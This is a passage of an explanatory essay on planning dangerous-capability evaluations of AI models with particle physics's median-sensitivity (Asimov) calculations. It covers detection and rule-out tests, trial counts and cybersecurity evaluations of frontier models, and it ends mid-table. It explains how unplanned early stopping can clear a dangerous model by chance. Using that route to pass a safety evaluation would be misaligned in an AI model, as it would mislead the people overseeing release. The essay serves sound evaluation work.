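# Sizing dangerous-capability evaluations in advance with the sensitivity calculations of particle physics

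## What must a dangerous-capability evaluation decide, and why does the number of trials matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could enable serious harm, whatever people ordinarily use the model for. The harms that developers worry about most include cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model and sometimes during training. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno describes the purpose as finding out what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. The relevant comparison is with the tools the actor already has.

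An evaluation is made up of trials, each of which is one scored attempt by the model at one task. For example, an evaluator might give the model a program with a known security flaw and score the trial as a success if the model writes code that exploits the flaw. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. The evaluator therefore wants to know the success rate, which is the probability that a trial succeeds.

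That rate also depends on the elicitation setup, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning (additional training for a purpose) and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since superseded. In the first published test, it exploited 5 percent of a set of memory flaws. When other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt. A reported success rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup.

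### How results feed a release decision

Several developers have written down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated evaluations. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has reached the level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

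On August 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. A later test used 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI built this test because Astra had scored 100 percent on an older benchmark, and the company suspected that the model had been trained on some of its material. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both through previously unknown flaws. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later with added safeguards (*Safety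 overview*, 2026).

OpenAI reached this conclusion by weighing benchmarks and expert work together. Its Critical threshold refers to working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" but gives no success rate. A statistical plan needs a number, so somebody has to translate this description into one before the calculations below can start.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

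In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out a capability, and in September it said that the capability was present. An evaluation can support a claim of presence or of absence, but each claim needs its own test.

A detection test is meant to show that a capability is present by rejecting a harmless baseline rate. A rule-out test is meant to show that the capability is below a threshold by rejecting a dangerous rate. Physicists call the first discovery and the second exclusion. Failing at one does not mean succeeding at the other. If a model shows no convincing sign of a capability in a handful of trials, it may lack the capability, or there may have been too few trials to show it.

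Developers now make both kinds of claim in the same document. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but unable to supply what novel ones would require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar split from OpenAI in November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High level for AI self-improvement and its sibling model Sol does not. The negative claims are harder to support. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it holds its negative judgment on novel weapons "with some uncertainty". Part of any such uncertainty comes from the limited number of trials, and that part can be quantified.

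Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the negative claim as a one-sided statistical test of whether an evaluator has seen few enough successes in a number of independent trials to conclude that the true success rate is below a given threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart would object that no evaluation can put an upper bound on what a model can do, because someone may always find a better setup later. OpenAI concedes much of this in its framework, where it regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A rule-out test can therefore bound the success rate only under the setup that the evaluator used. Any conclusion about setups that nobody tried needs a further argument, which more trials of the same kind will not provide.

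### A worked example with 20 trials

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 independent trials at one task. Suppose also that a success rate of 5 percent would be harmless and a rate of 20 percent would be dangerous. Both figures are invented for illustration. (Twenty attempts at one task are also a simpler case than one attempt at each of 20 tasks, like the V8 flaws, where some tasks are harder than others.)

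The first case is detection, which uses a hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is 5 percent and checks whether the results are too surprising to fit that assumption. At that rate, the model should succeed about once in 20 trials. Suppose it succeeds four times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the assumption is true. It is 0.016 for four or more successes and 0.075 for three or more. A common convention is to reject the assumption when the p-value is below 0.05, so four successes are enough to claim detection and three are not.

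A p-value is calculated by assuming a harmless rate, so it cannot be the probability that the model is harmless, though it is easy to misread it that way.

Physicists usually convert the p-value into a significance, written Z, which expresses it as a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution (the bell curve). A larger Z means a more surprising result. A one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to Z = 1.64. Four successes give Z = 2.15, and three give Z = 1.44.

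The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the evaluator rejects a true statement. With a cutoff of four successes in 20 trials, a model whose real success rate is 5 percent will reach the cutoff 1.6 percent of the time. A false negative occurs when the evaluator fails to reject a false statement. A model whose real rate is 20 percent will still produce three or fewer successes in 41 percent of such evaluations. The remaining 59 percent is the test's power, the probability of rejecting the tested statement when a stated alternative is true. Power depends on the alternative. If the model's real rate were 50 percent, the same test would almost always reject the tested statement.

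One more concept is the likelihood, which is the probability of the exact result observed, viewed as a function of the assumed success rate. For *k* successes in *n* trials at success rate *p* it is

L(*p*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) counts the ways of placing *k* successes among *n* trials. For four successes in 20, the likelihood is 0.013 at a rate of 5 percent and 0.218 at a rate of 20 percent. The second rate explains the result about 16 times better than the first. No rate explains it better than 20 percent, which is simply the observed proportion, four out of 20. Physicists build their tests out of ratios like this one.

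The rule-out test uses the same 20 trials to test the statement that the success rate is 20 percent, and a surprising result is one with too few successes. A model with a 20 percent rate would fail every trial in 1.2 percent of evaluations and succeed at most once in 6.9 percent. At the 0.05 cutoff, the test therefore rules out the dangerous rate only if every trial fails. A model with a harmless 5 percent rate fails every trial in 36 percent of evaluations, so the test's power is 36 percent.

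One, two or three successes in 20 trials support neither claim. A harmless model with a 5 percent success rate would produce such a result 63 percent of the time, leaving the evaluator unable to make either claim after all 20 trials.

### Which mistake lets a dangerous model through

In a rule-out test, the hypothesis being tested is that the model is dangerous. A false positive means wrongly rejecting that hypothesis, and so clearing a dangerous model. This is the reverse of a false alarm, which is how people from other fields tend to think of a false positive.

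| What goes wrong, with 20 trials | Detection test (rejects 5% at four or more successes) | Rule-out test (rejects 20% at no successes) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate is 20%, and the danger goes unnoticed | False negative, 41% | False positive, 1.2% |
| True rate is 5%, and the model gets no benefit of the doubt | False positive, 1.6% | False negative, 64% |

The evaluator controls the false positive rate directly, by choosing a cutoff that caps it at 5 percent whatever the number of trials. The false negative rate has no such cap, and the evaluator can lower it only by running more trials or accepting a looser cutoff.

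A small rule-out test seldom clears a dangerous model, but it seldom clears a harmless one either. With only five trials it could not clear any model, since one with a 20 percent success rate would fail all five about a third of the time. A small detection test is misleading if anyone takes a failure to detect the capability as a sign of safety. With five trials, detection takes two successes, and a model with a 20 percent success rate falls short of that 74 percent of the time. A developer who releases any model that does not trip the detection test could therefore make release easier by testing less. OpenAI's conduct in August points toward a better rule, which is to treat a failure to rule out the capability as itself a reason for caution.

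Holding back a harmless model also has drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's delays to release and internal use as costly. Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards, not responding to a mistaken test result, but a false alarm could cause a similar delay. Missing a real danger is worse, but frequent needless delays will put developers under pressure to loosen the test.

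More trials reduce both problems. With 40 trials instead of 20, and the same 0.05 cutoff, five or more successes are enough for detection and three or fewer are enough for a rule-out. The power of the detection test rises from 59 to 92 percent, and that of the rule-out test from 36 to 86 percent. Only a result of exactly four successes supports neither claim. A larger evaluation can support both claims at once. For example, twelve successes in 100 trials would reject both the 5 percent rate and the 20 percent rate, which suggests that the model is better than the baseline but short of the threshold.

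### Why the count should be fixed beforehand

Trials cost money, so an evaluator has reason not to run as many as time allows. A multiple-choice question costs almost nothing, but an attempt to break into a hardened browser can occupy an AI agent for hours and then require an expert to check the result. Doubling the number of trials roughly doubles the cost, so it is worth knowing beforehand whether the evaluator would learn anything from the extra ones.

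Evaluators also have little time before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, received access to the model on October 26 and updated versions on November 6, then delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It had 18 days in all, and only a week to rerun any tests on the updated versions. An evaluator who discovers in the second week that three times as many trials are needed is unlikely to have time to run them.

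The last reason is the temptation to stop at a convenient result. Suppose an evaluator would like to clear a model whose true success rate is 20 percent. If the evaluator commits to 40 trials and tests once at the end, the model passes 2.8 percent of the time. If the evaluator instead checks after every trial and stops as soon as the running total would pass the rule-out test, the model can first pass at trial 14, if it has failed every trial so far, and has further chances at trials 22, 30 and 37. The chance of clearing the dangerous model by trial 40 is now 9.8 percent, nearly twice the 5 percent that the cutoff appears to guarantee. Each calculation is correct, but the evaluator has given the model several chances to pass and reported only one. This can happen without bad faith, since a team under deadline pressure may feel that a reassuring result is a natural place to stop.

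An evaluator can legitimately stop early by following a stopping rule chosen before seeing any results. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a sequential procedure that keeps the error guarantees and needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Without a stopping rule, the evaluator should commit to a number of trials in advance. OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds in advance and could set a trial count with them.

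To choose that count, an evaluator has to predict how a test will perform on a model that nobody has tested. Particle physicists face the same difficulty when they plan a search for a new particle. Their standard solution is to calculate the median sensitivity of the search, which is the significance that half of repeated experiments would exceed if the particle existed as assumed. They can do this with a single artificial data set, the Asimov data set, instead of thousands of simulated experiments. No published work appears to have applied this calculation to AI evaluations, so anyone who wants to use it there has to derive the AI version from its component parts. Can an evaluator use it to work out, before testing any model, how many trials a dangerous-capability evaluation needs?

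## How do physicists compute a search's sensitivity before it runs?

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other, and detectors record what comes out of each collision. To look for a new particle, physicists count the collisions, or events, that resemble what the particle would leave behind. Known processes also produce some of these events, which physicists call background. The Higgs boson occasionally decays into two photons, for example, but ordinary collisions produce photon pairs too, and sprays of other particles can look like photons. A discovery is an excess of events over the background that is too large to attribute to chance.

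In an AI evaluation, the background corresponds to the successes a model would produce at a harmless baseline rate, and the signal to the extra successes that come from a dangerous capability.

Collecting collision data takes years, so physicists want to know beforehand how large an excess a planned search would typically find. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010) sets out the method the field now uses. It combines two theorems about likelihood ratios, from 1938 and 1943, with a single artificial data set.

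### A counting search

The simplest search produces one number, the count of selected events, *n*. Let *s* be the average number of events the new particle should contribute if the theory behind it is right, and *b* the average number from background. Physicists can calculate *s* from the theory and estimate *b* from simulations and earlier data, which is more than an AI evaluator can usually do.

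The count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times something happens when it has many independent chances to happen, each with a small probability. Its mean is μ*s* + *b*. The search tests the value of μ, the signal strength, which is 0 if the particle does not exist and 1 if it turns up exactly as often as the theory predicts.

The background *b* is a nuisance parameter, meaning an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the test is about. If *b* could take any value, a physicist could attribute any excess to a larger background than expected, and no count would be evidence of a signal. Physicists therefore usually constrain *b* with a control measurement, in which they count the events *m* in a separate sample where they expect no signal. The average of *m* is τ*b*, where τ is the size of the control sample relative to the main one. If τ = 2, for instance,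 the control sample contains on average twice as much background as the main sample.

The likelihood has to cover both observed counts, so it is a product of two Poisson terms:

L(μ, *b*) = [(μ*s* + *b*)^*n* e^(−(μ*s* + *b*)) / *n*!] × [(τ*b*)^*m* e^(−τ*b*) / *m*!].

### The profile likelihood ratio

Physicists compare hypotheses by a ratio of likelihoods, as in the earlier example with 20 trials, but with an extra step to deal with the background. The profile likelihood ratio for a tested signal strength μ is

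λ(μ) = (highest likelihood with μ held fixed) / (highest likelihood overall).

In the denominator, μ and *b* take the values that best fit the data. The best-fitting background is *m*/τ, because the control count alone determines it. The best-fitting signal strength, μ̂, is (*n* − *m*/τ)/*s*, which attributes the rest of the main count to the signal. In the numerator, μ stays at the tested value and the physicist refits only the background. When the tested value is zero, the refitted background is (*n* + *m*)/(1 + τ), the main sample's share when the total count is divided in proportion to sample size. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the tested strength fits the data almost as well as μ̂.

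Suppose a theory predicts 10 signal events, the control sample is the same size as the main one (τ = 1), and the counts are 20 in the main sample and 10 in the control sample. The best overall fit is a background of 10 in each sample and a signal strength of 1. If there is no signal, the best fit is a background of 15 in each sample, with the main count five above expectation and the control count five below. Neither deviation would be very surprising, and the data are only 5.5 times more likely under the best overall fit than under the best fit without a signal.

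Now suppose the physicists know for certain that the background is 10. Without a signal, chance must have produced 20 events where 10 were expected. The best fit now makes the data 48 times more likely than the no-signal explanation does. The main count is the same in both cases, so most of the evidence was lost when the background was uncertain.

The ratio accounts for an uncertainty only if the model includes it. Cowan and colleagues assume that the model is flexible enough to be true for some value of its parameters. If the background behaves differently in the control sample than in the main sample, and no parameter allows for the difference, the calculation leaves out the resulting error, and a larger control sample would not reveal it.

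### Separate statistics for discovery and exclusion

Taking −2 ln λ(μ) turns the ratio into a measure of disagreement that is zero when the tested strength fits perfectly and grows as the fit gets worse. This measure treats a deficit of events the same as an excess, which is wrong for a search because too few events would not normally be evidence of a new particle. Cowan and colleagues therefore define a separate statistic for each kind of claim.

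For discovery, the tested hypothesis is that there is no signal, and only an excess counts against it:

q₀ = −2 ln λ(0) if μ̂ ≥ 0, and q₀ = 0 otherwise.

For an upper limit, the tested hypothesis is a signal of strength μ, and only a shortfall counts against it:

q_μ = −2 ln λ(μ) if μ̂ ≤ μ, and q_μ = 0 otherwise.

These are the physicists' versions of the detection test and the rule-out test. By convention, physicists require much stronger evidence for a discovery than for an exclusion. A discovery needs a significance (Z) of at least 5, which corresponds to a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, while an exclusion usually needs only a p-value below 0.05, or Z = 1.64. An AI evaluator has reason to question this asymmetry, because missing a danger is usually the worse mistake in AI evaluation. The same formulas work with any pair of cutoffs.

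*Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (Demortier and Lyons, 2014) treats the two tests as a double test with four possible outcomes. The data may reject only the background-only hypothesis (a discovery), only the signal hypothesis (an exclusion), neither ("no decision"), or both. Rejecting both could mean that the new particle exists but turns up less often than predicted.

### The theorems of Wilks and Wald

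Suppose a search yields q₀ = 9. The p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a value at least that high. Physicists can estimate it by simulating the experiment many times with no signal, but this takes a lot of computation at the discovery threshold, Z = 5. Background alone reaches that threshold about once in 3.5 million experiments. Cowan and colleagues estimate that around 10⁸ simulated measurements are needed, of which only about 29 would pass. Physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass may have to repeat the simulations for every mass they consider.

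*The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* (Wilks, 1938) had removed the need for most of this. It showed that −2 ln λ follows a chi-square distribution when the tested hypothesis is true and the sample is large, whatever the details of the experiment. When the hypothesis fixes a single parameter, as it does here, this is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It does not depend on the true background level, which is unknown.

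To plan a search, physicists assume that the particle exists and calculate how strongly the data would then contradict the hypothesis that it does not. They therefore also need the test statistic's distribution when the tested hypothesis is false. Wald (1943), in *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses Concerning Several Parameters When the Number of Observations Is Large*, credited Wilks with the case of a true hypothesis and derived the distribution for a false one as well. The latter is a non-central chi-square distribution, which results from squaring a normal variable whose average is not zero.

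For a single tested parameter, both results follow from one approximation:

−2 ln λ(μ) ≈ (μ − μ̂)² / σ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the best-fitting strength μ̂ across repeated experiments. Near its peak, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola, so the penalty for moving away from the best fit grows with the square of the distance. In a large sample, μ̂ also follows a normal distribution centred on the true strength, μ′, so (μ − μ̂)/σ is normal with mean (μ − μ′)/σ and standard deviation 1. Its square follows Wald's distribution, which becomes Wilks's when the tested strength μ equals the true one and the mean is therefore zero. The error in the approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

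The one-sided statistics need a small adjustment. If there is no signal, the best-fitting strength comes out below zero in half of all experiments because the background happens to fall below its expected level, and q₀ is then zero by definition. In the other half, q₀ follows the chi-square distribution. Physicists call this mixture a half chi-square. Chernoff proved this result for one-sided tests of this type in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* (1954).

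The adjustment makes the final formula very simple. A standard normal variable lies more than 3 away from zero, in either direction, 0.27 percent of the time. For q₀ = 9 the p-value is half of that, 0.135 percent, which is the probability of lying more than 3 above zero. The significance is therefore 3, and in general

Z = √q₀.

The same argument gives Z = √q_μ for upper limits. A physicist with data in hand can now find the significance with a calculator.

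### One data set in place of thousands

A planner has no data to put into the formula, so the obvious approach is to simulate several thousand experiments that contain the assumed signal, calculate Z for each one, and use the median Z as the sensitivity.

Cowan and colleagues replace those experiments with the Asimov data set, in which every count equals its expected value. For the counting search with an assumed signal strength of μ′, it consists of *n* = μ′*s* + *b* and *m* = τ*b*. By definition, fitting this data set returns exactly the parameters used to create it. With μ′ = 1, for example, the best-fitting strength is (*s* + *b* − *b*)/*s* = 1. The counts can be fractions, such as 12.4 events, even though no experiment could record them. The factorials in the likelihood cancel when one likelihood is divided by another, and the remaining expression is valid for fractions too.

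The name comes from *Franchise*, a short story by Isaac Asimov in which a single voter, chosen as the most representative, replaces the whole electorate.

It may seem odd that one data set with no randomness in it can stand in for thousands that have plenty. The reason is that the significance depends on the data only through the best-fitting signal strength. In the large-sample approximation, Z = μ̂/σ whenever μ̂ is positive, so an experiment with a higher μ̂ always has a higher Z. Half of all experiments give a μ̂ above the true strength μ′. Those same experiments must give a Z above μ′/σ, which makes μ′/σ the median. In the Asimov data set μ̂ is exactly μ′, so its own significance is also μ′/σ. Therefore

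median Z = √q₀,A,

where q₀,A is the discovery statistic worked out on the Asimov data set. For exclusion, the planner assumes that there is no signal, sets *n* = *b* and *m* = τ*b*, and takes the square root of q_μ in the same way.

This argument depends on using the median rather than the average. Ranking the experiments by p-value or by significance puts the same experiment in the middle. The average significance, however, does not correspond to the average p-value, because the relation between the two is curved, so a planner would get different answers depending on which one they averaged.

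The median is still correct even if the parabola describes the likelihood poorly, as long as a higher μ̂ always means a higher Z. Cowan and colleagues give this as the reason the Asimov value is often more accurate than other large-sample estimates.

### A search with ten signal events and ten background events

When physicists know the background precisely, they can do without the control measurement. The discovery statistic for a count *n* above *b* is then 2(*n* ln(*n*/*b*) + *b* − *n*). Putting in the Asimov value *n* = *s* + *b* gives

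median Z = √(2[(*s* + *b*) ln(1 + *s*/*b*) − *s*]).

With *s* = 10 and *b* = 10, the expression in square brackets is 20 × ln 2 − 10 = 3.863. Doubling it gives 7.726, and the square root is 2.78. If the particle exists as assumed, half of such searches will yield a significance above about 2.78.

For decades, physicists used a shorter formula, *s*/√*b*. The background count has a standard deviation of √*b*, so the formula expresses the signal as a number of standard deviations. Here it gives 10/√10 = 3.16, which is too high because the formula treats the background count as a normal variable, and the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail. With an average background of 10, the true probability of 20 or more events is 0.35 percent, which is more than four times what the normal curve implies and corresponds to Z = 2.70. The median count in these searches is 20, so the exact median significance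 is 2.70. The full formula is off by 0.08 and the shorter one by 0.46.

The two formulas agree when the signal is small compared with the background. With *s* = 10, both give 0.32 when *b* = 1,000, but when *b* = 1 the full formula gives 5.7 and the shorter one gives 10. The difference matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, where the harmless rate may be close to zero and a capable model's successes could far outnumber the baseline ones.

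A more orthodox way to get σ is from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. With a signal strength of 1, this gives σ = √(*s* + *b*)/*s* = 0.447 and a median significance of 1/0.447 = 2.24, well below the exact 2.70. This method and the Asimov method would agree if the log-likelihood were a perfect parabola. Cowan and colleagues found the Asimov version closer to the true distribution in several of their examples.

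Physicists can also use the formula to calculate how much data a search needs. Collecting *k* times as much data multiplies both *s* and *b* by *k*, which multiplies the statistic by *k* and the significance by √*k*. To raise the median significance from 2.78 to 5, the search needs (5/2.78)² = 3.2 times as much data. The shorter formula gives a factor of 2.5, so a team that relied on it would stop collecting too early. An AI evaluator would want to do the same calculation for the number of trials.

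### When the background is uncertain

With a control measurement, the Asimov data set has two entries, *n* = *s* + *b* and *m* = τ*b*. Working through the same steps with the refitted background gives

median Z = √(−2[(*s* + *b*) ln((*s* + (1 + τ)*b*) / ((1 + τ)(*s* + *b*))) + τ*b* ln(1 + *s*/((1 + τ)*b*))]).

Cowan presented this formula at a conference in 2012 and derived it in a draft note from May of that year, *Discovery sensitivity for a counting experiment with background uncertainty* (Cowan, 2012). Other physicists adopted it, but it had no formal publication to cite until *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (Canonero and Cowan, 2026), which also provides corrections for very small counts.

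For the earlier example of ten signal events and ten background events, with a control sample of the same size as the main one, the first logarithm is ln(30/40) = −0.288 and the second is ln(1.5) = 0.405. Twenty times the first plus ten times the second is −1.699. Multiplying by −2 gives 3.398, and the square root is 1.84. For these same counts, 20 in the main sample and 10 in the control sample, the best fit was only 5.5 times better than the no-signal explanation.

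Physicists have often used a shorter formula for this case too. It adds the variance of the background estimate from the control measurement, σ_b² = *b*/τ, to the variance of the count itself. The formula is *s*/√(*b* + σ_b²), which here gives 10/√20 = 2.24. Canonero and Cowan show that it is the limit of the full formula when the signal is small compared with the background and the control sample is large compared with the main one, but neither condition holds in this example.

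The next table repeats the calculation for larger control samples. The last two columns show how much more data the search would need to reach a median significance of 5 if the control sample grows in proportion to the main one.

| Control sample | Median Z, full formula | Median Z, shorter formula | Data needed, full formula | Data needed, shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size (τ = 1) | 1.84 | 2.24 | 7.4 times | 5.0 times |
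| Twice the size (τ = 2) | 2.17 | 2.58 | 5.3 times | 3.8 times |
| Ten times the size (τ = 10) | 2.62 | 3.02 | 3.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Background known exactly | 2.78 | 3.16 | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |

Replacing a control sample of equal size with one ten times larger halves the main data that the search needs. Enlarging it further gains little, since even perfect knowledge of the background would only lower the factor from 3.7 to 3.2. Physicists can use the formula to decide how to divide their effort between the two samples. An evaluator who is unsure of the harmless baseline rate would face a similar choice between testing the new model and measuring the baseline more carefully.

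### Planning for an exclusion

If the particle does not exist, the same search can hope to rule it out. The planner now assumes no signal, so with a precisely known background the Asimov count is *n* = *b*, and the tested hypothesis is a signal of full strength. Putting these into q_μ gives

median Z = √(2[*s* − *b* ln(1 + *s*/*b*)]).

With ten expected signal events and ten expected background events, the expected significance for exclusion is √(2 × 3.069) = 2.48, well above the required 1.64. The same counts give 2.78 for discovery. The exclusion figure is lower because the hypothesis being tested predicts 20 events instead of 10, and a larger expected count fluctuates more.

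Physicists often report the result as an upper limit, the smallest signal strength that the data exclude. Here the median significance falls to 1.64 at a strength of 0.61, so the search would typically rule out a signal of more than about six events. The exact Poisson calculation gives about seven, so the approximation is somewhat optimistic at counts this small.

A search that can barely tell signal from background will still exclude the signal hypothesis about 5 percent of the time, because that is the test's built-in false positive rate. This problem will be familiar from AI evaluations. Demortier and Lyons explain that statisticians see nothing wrong with this but particle physicists find it unsatisfactory. Many physicists therefore use a stricter criterion called CLs. They divide the p-value of the signal hypothesis by the probability of a count at least that low under background alone,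 and exclude the signal only if the result is below 0.05. If the search cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the ratio is close to 1 and no exclusion is possible.

In a typical experiment with no signal, the probability in the denominator is one half, so the median CLs is twice the median p-value. In the example, the median p-value is 0.007 and the median CLs is 0.013, so the search would still be expected to exclude the signal. The extra protection weakens a sensitive search very little. A comparable rule for AI evaluations would stop a developer from clearing a model because of a lucky result on a test that could not have detected the danger.

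### Combining several searches

A real search usually combines several counts. *Discovery potential for the Standard Model Higgs at ATLAS* (Cowan, 2009) describes how ATLAS, one of the large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, planned to look for the Higgs boson in several kinds of decay, including pairs of photons, pairs of tau particles and sets of four lighter leptons. Each kind of decay, or channel, has its own background, but all the channels share one signal strength, so their likelihoods multiply and the logarithms add. In the simplest case, where the channels have no nuisance parameters in common, the squares of their median significances also add. For example, two channels with median significances of 3 and 4 would give a combined median of 5.

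The study predicted that a modest first batch of collision data, two inverse femtobarns, would give a median discovery significance of at least 5 if the Higgs boson's mass was between 143 and 179 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). If there was no Higgs boson, ATLAS expected to exclude masses down to 115 GeV, close to an earlier collider's limit of 114.4 GeV. Simulations indicated that the large-sample formulas were reliable for about two inverse femtobarns of data or more.

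The Higgs boson turned out to have a mass of about 125 GeV, outside the range where the first batch would have been enough. The forecast remained valid because it contained a separate conditional prediction for each possible mass, and physicists could use the one that applied once they knew more. A planner who does not know a model's true success rate can likewise calculate the sensitivity for a range of assumed rates.

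ATLAS was using representative data sets by 2008 on intuitive grounds, and the 2010 paper justified the practice mathematically. The method then became routine. The experiment's *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) used Asimov data sets to calculate the limits expected without a Higgs boson and compared them with the observed limits. *Generalized asymptotic formulae for estimating statistical significance in high energy physics analyses* (Basso, 2021) extended the discovery formulas to any number of signal and control samples.

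### How far a single experiment can fall from the median

Only one of the imagined experiments will take place, and its Z may fall below the median. In the large-sample theory, the best-fitting strength μ̂ varies around the true strength with a standard deviation of σ. Since Z = μ̂/σ, Z varies around its median with a standard deviation of about 1. To get the range for fluctuations of *N* standard deviations, the planner adds *N* to the median and subtracts *N* from it, replacing any negative result with zero.

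In the example with a known background, about 68 percent of searches should yield a significance between 1.78 and 3.78. The Poisson distribution gives nearly the same range. With an average of 20 events, the count falls between 16 and 24 in 69 percent of experiments, and the discovery formula converts those counts to significances of 1.74 and 3.74. Upper limits have a similar band around their median of μ′ + 1.64σ, and replacing 1.64 with 1.64 ± *N* gives its edges.

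The same reasoning connects median sensitivity to power. A search passes a cutoff whenever its significance exceeds it, so

power ≈ Φ(median Z − cutoff Z),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a median of 2.78 and a cutoff of 1.64, the power is Φ(1.14), or 87 percent. The exact Poisson test at the same 5 percent level needs 16 events and has a power of 84 percent.

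If the median equals the cutoff, the power is 50 percent. A team that collects 3.2 times as much data to bring its median to 5 will still miss the discovery threshold about half the time, even if the particle is exactly as the theory describes. Physicists can accept this because they can usually keep taking data. An evaluator with a release date may not be able to, and so should aim for a median well above the cutoff. The median must exceed the cutoff by 0.84 for a power of 80 percent, and by 1.64 for 95 percent.

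Demortier and Lyons describe a stricter definition of sensitivity, proposed by the physicist Punzi, that includes this margin. It defines sensitivity as the weakest signal that the search would have, say, a 95 percent chance of discovering. Above that strength, any result will rule out at least one of the two hypotheses. Meeting this standard in the running example would take roughly six times the original data, instead of 3.2 times.

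The median can also fall when an experiment takes more data, an absurd result that Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020) point out in *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments*. This happens because counts come in whole numbers. The Asimov formula smooths over the resulting jumps, which makes it convenient for planning, but it can therefore miss a real loss of power when the expected counts are small.

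## What does the calculation give for an evaluation scored pass or fail?

Unlike a collider search, an AI evaluation has a fixed number of trials, *n*, so it can have at most *n* successes. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution instead of the Poisson distribution, and the binomial formula is the likelihood given earlier for *k* successes in *n* trials. The rest of the physicists' method still applies. The derivation below is original but uses standard ingredients.

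### From the likelihood to the median significance

Let *p*₀ be the success rate the evaluator hopes to reject, and *p*₁ the rate the planner assumes is true. In a detection test, *p*₀ is the harmless baseline and *p*₁ is higher. In a rule-out test, *p*₀ is the dangerous rate and *p*₁ is lower. Both rates are inputs to the calculation, and finding sensible values is a separate problem.

Suppose that the trials are independent and share one success rate. The rate that best fits *k* successes is the observed proportion, *p̂* = *k*/*n*. There are no nuisance parameters yet, so the profile likelihood ratio is simply the likelihood at *p*₀ divided by the likelihood at *p̂*, and

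−2 ln λ(*p*₀) = 2[*k* ln(*p̂*/*p*₀) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *p̂*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

In the Asimov data set the number of successes equals its expected value, *n* × *p*₁. That is two successes in 10 trials at a rate of 20 percent, or 0.54 of a success in 27 trials at 2 percent. The best-fitting rate is then exactly *p*₁, every term contains a factor of *n*, and the square root gives

median Z = √(2*n* × KL(*p*₁‖*p*₀)),

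where

KL(*p*₁‖*p*₀) = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

This last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence against *p*₀ a trial provides on average when the true rate is *p*₁. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under *p*₁ than under *p*₀, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under *p*₁. The divergence is zero if the two rates are equal and positive otherwise.

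For example, a success is four times as likely at a rate of 20 percent as at 5 percent, and a failure is 0.842 times as likely. If the true rate is 20 percent, a fifth of the trials succeed, so the divergence is 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842 = 0.140. Swapping the two rates gives 0.094. Detecting a 20 percent rate against a 5 percent baseline is therefore easier than ruling out 20 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

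When the rates *p*₀ and *p*₁ are both small, *n* × KL approaches (*s* + *b*) ln(1 + *s*/*b*) − *s*, where *b* = *np*₀ and *s* + *b* = *np*₁. This is the expression in the physicists' formula for a known background. The two match because a collider search is the limiting case of a pass-or-fail evaluation, with very many trials that seldom succeed.

To find the number of trials, set the median significance equal to the cutoff *z* and solve:

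*n* = *z*² / (2 × KL(*p*₁‖*p*₀)).

At 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.645 and *z*² is 2.706.

### Three designs at 95 percent confidence

| Purpose | Tested rate *p*₀ | Assumed true rate *p*₁ | KL divergence | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
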